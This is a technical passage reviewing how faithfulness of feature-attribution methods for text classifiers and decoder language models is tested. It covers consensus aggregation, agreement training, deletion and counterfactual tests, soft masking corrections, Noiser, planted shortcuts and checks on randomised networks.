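A user could also combine conflicting attributions into one. Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez (2023), in *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus*, tested six ways of doing this on four generated tables. Each table had 20 to 75 columns, and a known rule determined the outcome from three or four of them. The researchers trained five kinds of model on each table, for 20 tests in total.

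The result depended heavily on how they combined the scores. Averaging each feature's rank found the relevant features in only 2 of the 20 tests, and the harmonic mean found them in none. Their own formula, which puts the scores on a common scale and gives more weight to accurate models and confident predictions, did best. But if all the attributions come from one model, the accuracy weight multiplies every score by the same amount, so it cannot change the ranking.

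The tests also assume that a good attribution recovers the rule behind the data. One of the models had an AUC of about 0.6, barely better than guessing, so it may have relied on the wrong columns. A faithful attribution would then highlight those columns and fail the test.

Averaging also makes the scores harder to interpret. For a + b − ab + 0.3c, averaging the leave-one-out scores and the Shapley values gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.3). The 0.25 for a and for b is neither the effect of removing that word nor its fair share of the total.

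### Training a model so that methods agree

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues changed the model instead. They trained small neural networks on three tables to minimise

(1 − λ) · prediction error + λ · disagreement

where the disagreement term depends on the Pearson and Spearman correlations between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. A larger λ puts more weight on agreement.

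With λ = 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods on the California Housing data rose from 87% to 96%. It also rose from 56% to 79% between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training did not use. The cost in accuracy varied between datasets:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Network, λ = 0 | Network, λ = 0.5 | Network, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 77.9% |
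| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 79.0% |

At λ = 0.5, the loss was at most 1.7 percentage points. But on California Housing, that was half of the network's advantage over logistic regression, which is much easier to explain.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether agreement training had only made the methods agree on meaningless scores. They doubled the number of columns by adding random ones and counted how often a random column reached the top five. With agreement training, this rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1% for LIME on Electricity and from 43.1% to 0.1% for SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing, but rose from 8.7% to 20.4% for SHAP on California Housing. Random rankings would give over 98%, so the attributions still contained information, but this test cannot show whether the real columns were in the right order.

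The retrained networks are more linear, but that may not fully explain why attribution methods agree more on them. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, also lowered the measured non-linearity but barely changed agreement. However, the measure is the absolute error of a linear fit to the logits, so weight decay could have lowered it just by shrinking the logits.

As with tying, retraining produces a different model, so it cannot help someone explain a decision the original model already made. Schwarzschild and colleagues also did not test whether people make better judgements about the retrained models, and they used only tables that had six or seven columns before they added the random ones.

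### Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most tests of faithfulness change the input according to an attribution and see how the model responds. Let R be the k highest-scored tokens and f the target score, usually the probability of the predicted class. Two common measures are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness, since removing the important tokens should lower the target score. Its sufficiency value should be close to zero, since those tokens alone should nearly preserve the target score. A deletion test removes tokens one at a time, starting with the highest attribution score, and computes the area under the curve of target scores, where lower is better. An insertion test adds tokens to an empty input in the same order, so a higher area is better.

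These tests can favour opposite methods even when both methods are exact. The table applies them to the top word in each three-word example:

| Test | Method | a + b − ab + 0.3c | ab + 0.6c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, k = 1 (higher is better) | Leave-one-out | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| | Shapley value | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sufficiency, k = 1 (lower is better) | Leave-one-out | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| | Shapley value | 0.3 | 1.0 |
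| Deletion, area under the curve (lower is better) | Leave-one-out | 2.65 | 2.0 |
| | Shapley value | 2.25 | 1.8 |

Leave-one-out always does best on comprehensiveness at k = 1 because it computes exactly that quantity. The Shapley value does best on the other two tests here. A method can therefore do best because it resembles the test, and choosing a test partly involves deciding what the scores should mean.

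### Unnatural text and fluent counterfactuals

Deleting or masking tokens to test an attribution produces text unlike what the model saw in training. If the prediction then changes, the cause may be the missing information or the strange input. Some researchers retrain the model on partly erased texts, but this takes a lot of compute and tests the attributions on a different model.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, test attribution methods by replacing the tokens each method ranks as most important with fluent text. They mask the top 10% of tokens and have a second language model, the editor, fill the gaps so that the text fits another label. If the classifier's prediction does not change, they mask 20%, and so on up to 50%. They rate an attribution method higher if the prediction flips with fewer masked tokens.

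They tested two versions of the decoder Gemma-2B, one fine-tuned on each dataset and one trained to follow instructions in general. They counted an altered text as unnatural if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts. For the instruction-following version on SST-2, 1% to 11% of the texts that the editors rewrote were unnatural by this measure, compared with 20% to 81% of those with deleted tokens and at least 93% of those with mask or unknown-word tokens.

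For the fine-tuned version, the figure was below 3% with every kind of replacement, including mask tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to such changes, so the check may no longer work, and the low figure probably does not mean that text full of mask tokens looks normal.

The next table shows the average percentage of tokens masked, where lower is better and 50 is the maximum. Each value is an average over three editors.

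| Method | SST-2, fine-tuned | IMDb, fine-tuned | AG News, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruct | IMDb, instruct | AG News, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Gradient×Input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
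| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
| Random scores | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

On the fine-tuned model, the plain gradient did best on the film reviews, and leave-one-out did best on the news texts. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP did no better than random scores. On the instruction-following model, the methods differed less, and on AG News no method consistently beat random scores.

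Integrated Gradients may have done poorly because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran it with a zero baseline and only five steps, which is usually too few for an accurate result.

The three editors ranked the attribution methods similarly on both models. On the instruction-following model, rankings from the other kinds of replacement correlated poorly with one another. The editors' agreement is reassuring, but all three could share a bias. An editor works best at positions where new text can easily change the label, and the original words at those positions may not have caused the prediction. For instance, an editor can insert "not" in a gap before "good", even if the token removed from that gap had no effect.

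### Soft masking and the number of words kept

Zhao and Shan's comparison of ReAGent with other methods on decoders used a different remedy for unnatural text. Instead of removing the top tokens, they masked each token at random with a probability that depends on its score. This gives two metrics. With scores sᵢ between 0 and 1, Soft-NS keeps token i's embedding with probability sᵢ and otherwise sets it to zero. Soft-NC does the reverse and removes the embedding with probability sᵢ. If D is the distance between the model's next-token distributions before and after masking, and D₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero, then

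Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

Soft-NC = D / D₀

A high Soft-NS means the kept tokens preserve the prediction, and a high Soft-NC means removing them changes it. But doubling all the scores would keep twice as many tokens for Soft-NS and remove twice as many for Soft-NC. Both metrics would usually improve, even though the ranking of the tokens had not changed.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this effect on film reviews from IMDb with Llama-3.1-8B:

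| Method | Expected number of words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Gradient×Input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing is a perturbation method that sets a token's internal representations to zero. Random scores came second, presumably because they kept the most words.

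Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each attribution so that the average equals a fixed value π:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. All methods then keep the same expected number of words. The power preserves the ranking and changes only the gaps between scores. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the resulting curve.

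On IMDb, the correction nearly reversed the Soft-NS ranking. Attention and Value Zeroing, the two lowest in the table, took the top two places on both Llama and Mistral-7B, and random scores came last on both. Averaged over five datasets, no method was clearly best. ReAGent beat only random scores on both models, although Huang and Chan ran it with reduced settings to save time. The result casts doubt on the earlier finding that ReAGent was consistently more faithful.

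Grad-ELLM had the highest average on the corrected Soft-NC for both models. This lead depends on one dataset, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a text. On one model, the BoolQ values reach 2.4, while those for the other datasets stay below 0.9, so BoolQ dominates the average. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would rank fourth on that model and second on the other.

The corrected Soft-NC also does not reliably distinguish good attributions from random ones. On SST-2, random scores beat every method on one model and every method except Grad-ELLM on the other. Huang and Chan note that most methods beat random scores only when π is above about 0.5, and that it is unclear whether the cause is the attributions or how much context the task needs. The correction also does not fix the original problem of unnatural inputs, since a sentence with zeroed embeddings still resembles nothing in the training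 data.

### Noiser and the changing winner

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that adds random noise to embeddings instead of removing tokens. For each token, the method searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's prediction unchanged. It then takes the smallest of these amounts, adds that much noise to one token at a time, and scores each token by how much the probability of the original answer falls.

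They compared it with nine older methods on six decoders and three tasks: completing a fact, completing a text that depends on a distant word, and continuing a biography. Their measure of faithfulness is the sum of Soft-NC and Soft-NS, relative to random scores. Noiser came first in all 18 combinations of model and task. The best of the older methods kept changing:

| Model | Facts | Distant words | Biographies |
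|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | Grad-SHAP | DeepLIFT | Leave-one-out |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Gradient×Input | Leave-one-out | Leave-one-out |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Grad-SHAP | Grad-SHAP | Leave-one-out |
| Gemma-2-2B | Leave-one-out | Leave-one-out | Leave-one-out |
| Gemma-2-9B | Integrated Gradients | Leave-one-out | Sequential Integrated Gradients |
| Llama-3-8B | Leave-one-out | Leave-one-out | Leave-one-out |

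Leave-one-out won 11 of the 18 comparisons among the older methods, including five of the six on biographies, but only two of the six on facts. One entry is doubtful because, on the distant-word task, eight of the nine older methods have the same scores to four decimal places on both Gemma models, which looks like a copying error.

Noiser's lead is also hard to interpret, because the uncorrected soft metrics give better results to methods with high average scores. Huang and Chan did not test Noiser, so it is unknown how much of the lead would remain after their correction.

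A different method came first under another metric. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues showed a larger language model, Llama-3.3-70B, only the half of the words that each method ranked highest and asked it to complete the fact. It answered correctly in 51% of cases on average with leave-one-out's words, 45% with Noiser's and 39% with LIME's. This measures whether the words are informative to another model, which could answer "basketball" after seeing "LeBron James" whether or not the original model relied on the name. The metric is therefore closer to a test of how convincing an attribution is than of how faithful it is.

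### Planted shortcuts

A test with a known answer avoids some of these problems. In their test with planted words, Bastings and colleagues added copies of real texts that contained one of three kinds of shortcut:

- A single word gives away the label.
- A word gives away the label only if another special word is also present.
- The order of two special words determines the label.

The added texts made each dataset 20% larger. The trained models reached at least 99.7% accuracy on new texts with shortcuts, while models that had never seen the shortcuts scored 50%, so the planted words must have driven the predictions. The test measures precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that are planted words, with one or two top tokens depending on the shortcut. The table averages their results over three datasets and three kinds of shortcut:

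| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Gradient, average over the vector | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Scoring words by the length of the gradient vector was the best method on BERT but among the worst on the LSTM. Averaging the vector's values instead lets positive and negative values cancel, and precision on BERT falls from 0.98 to 0.42. The plain gradient's poor ranks for single planted words on BERT appear to come from this averaged version, since precision with the vector's length was 0.99 on the same shortcuts. Gradient methods are therefore less uniformly weak on BERT than those ranks suggest, although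 Gradient×Input and most versions of Integrated Gradients also did badly.

Results on easy shortcuts did not always carry over to harder ones. On IMDb with the LSTM, Gradient×Input had a precision of 1.00 for single-word shortcuts but only 0.35 when a second word had to be present, so a developer who tested it only on single words would have trusted it too much.

Planted words are strong, artificial cues, and they give a known answer for only one or two tokens. Jukić and colleagues point out that such tests don't measure the relative importance of the rest of the text. The tests are most useful to developers who suspect a particular kind of shortcut, because they can plant a similar one and see which method finds it on the same architecture.

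### Attributions on random networks

Another check, which doesn't require a known answer, is to apply the same method to a network with random weights, since that network cannot have learned anything about the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. An analysis that was standard at the time found "active" brain regions because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

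The paper reviews similar failures in AI research. In one, attribution maps for images still looked plausible after researchers had randomised the network's weights. If a map barely changes when the weights do, it cannot be evidence of what the network learned. For example, a map that highlights the outlines of objects may depend more on the image than on the network.

The paper proposes comparing every result on a trained network with results on randomised networks. A stricter comparison, using a network with only one block of layers randomised or a partly trained copy, can show whether an attribution depends on a particular stage of computation or training.

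A plausible attribution on a network with random weights can still be faithful, because the network computes a function and the word "great" may happen to have a large effect on its output. This doesn't show that the network understands sentiment. Randomising the weights can expose a method whose scores ignore them, but if the scores of two conflicting methods both change, the test gives no reason to prefer either one.
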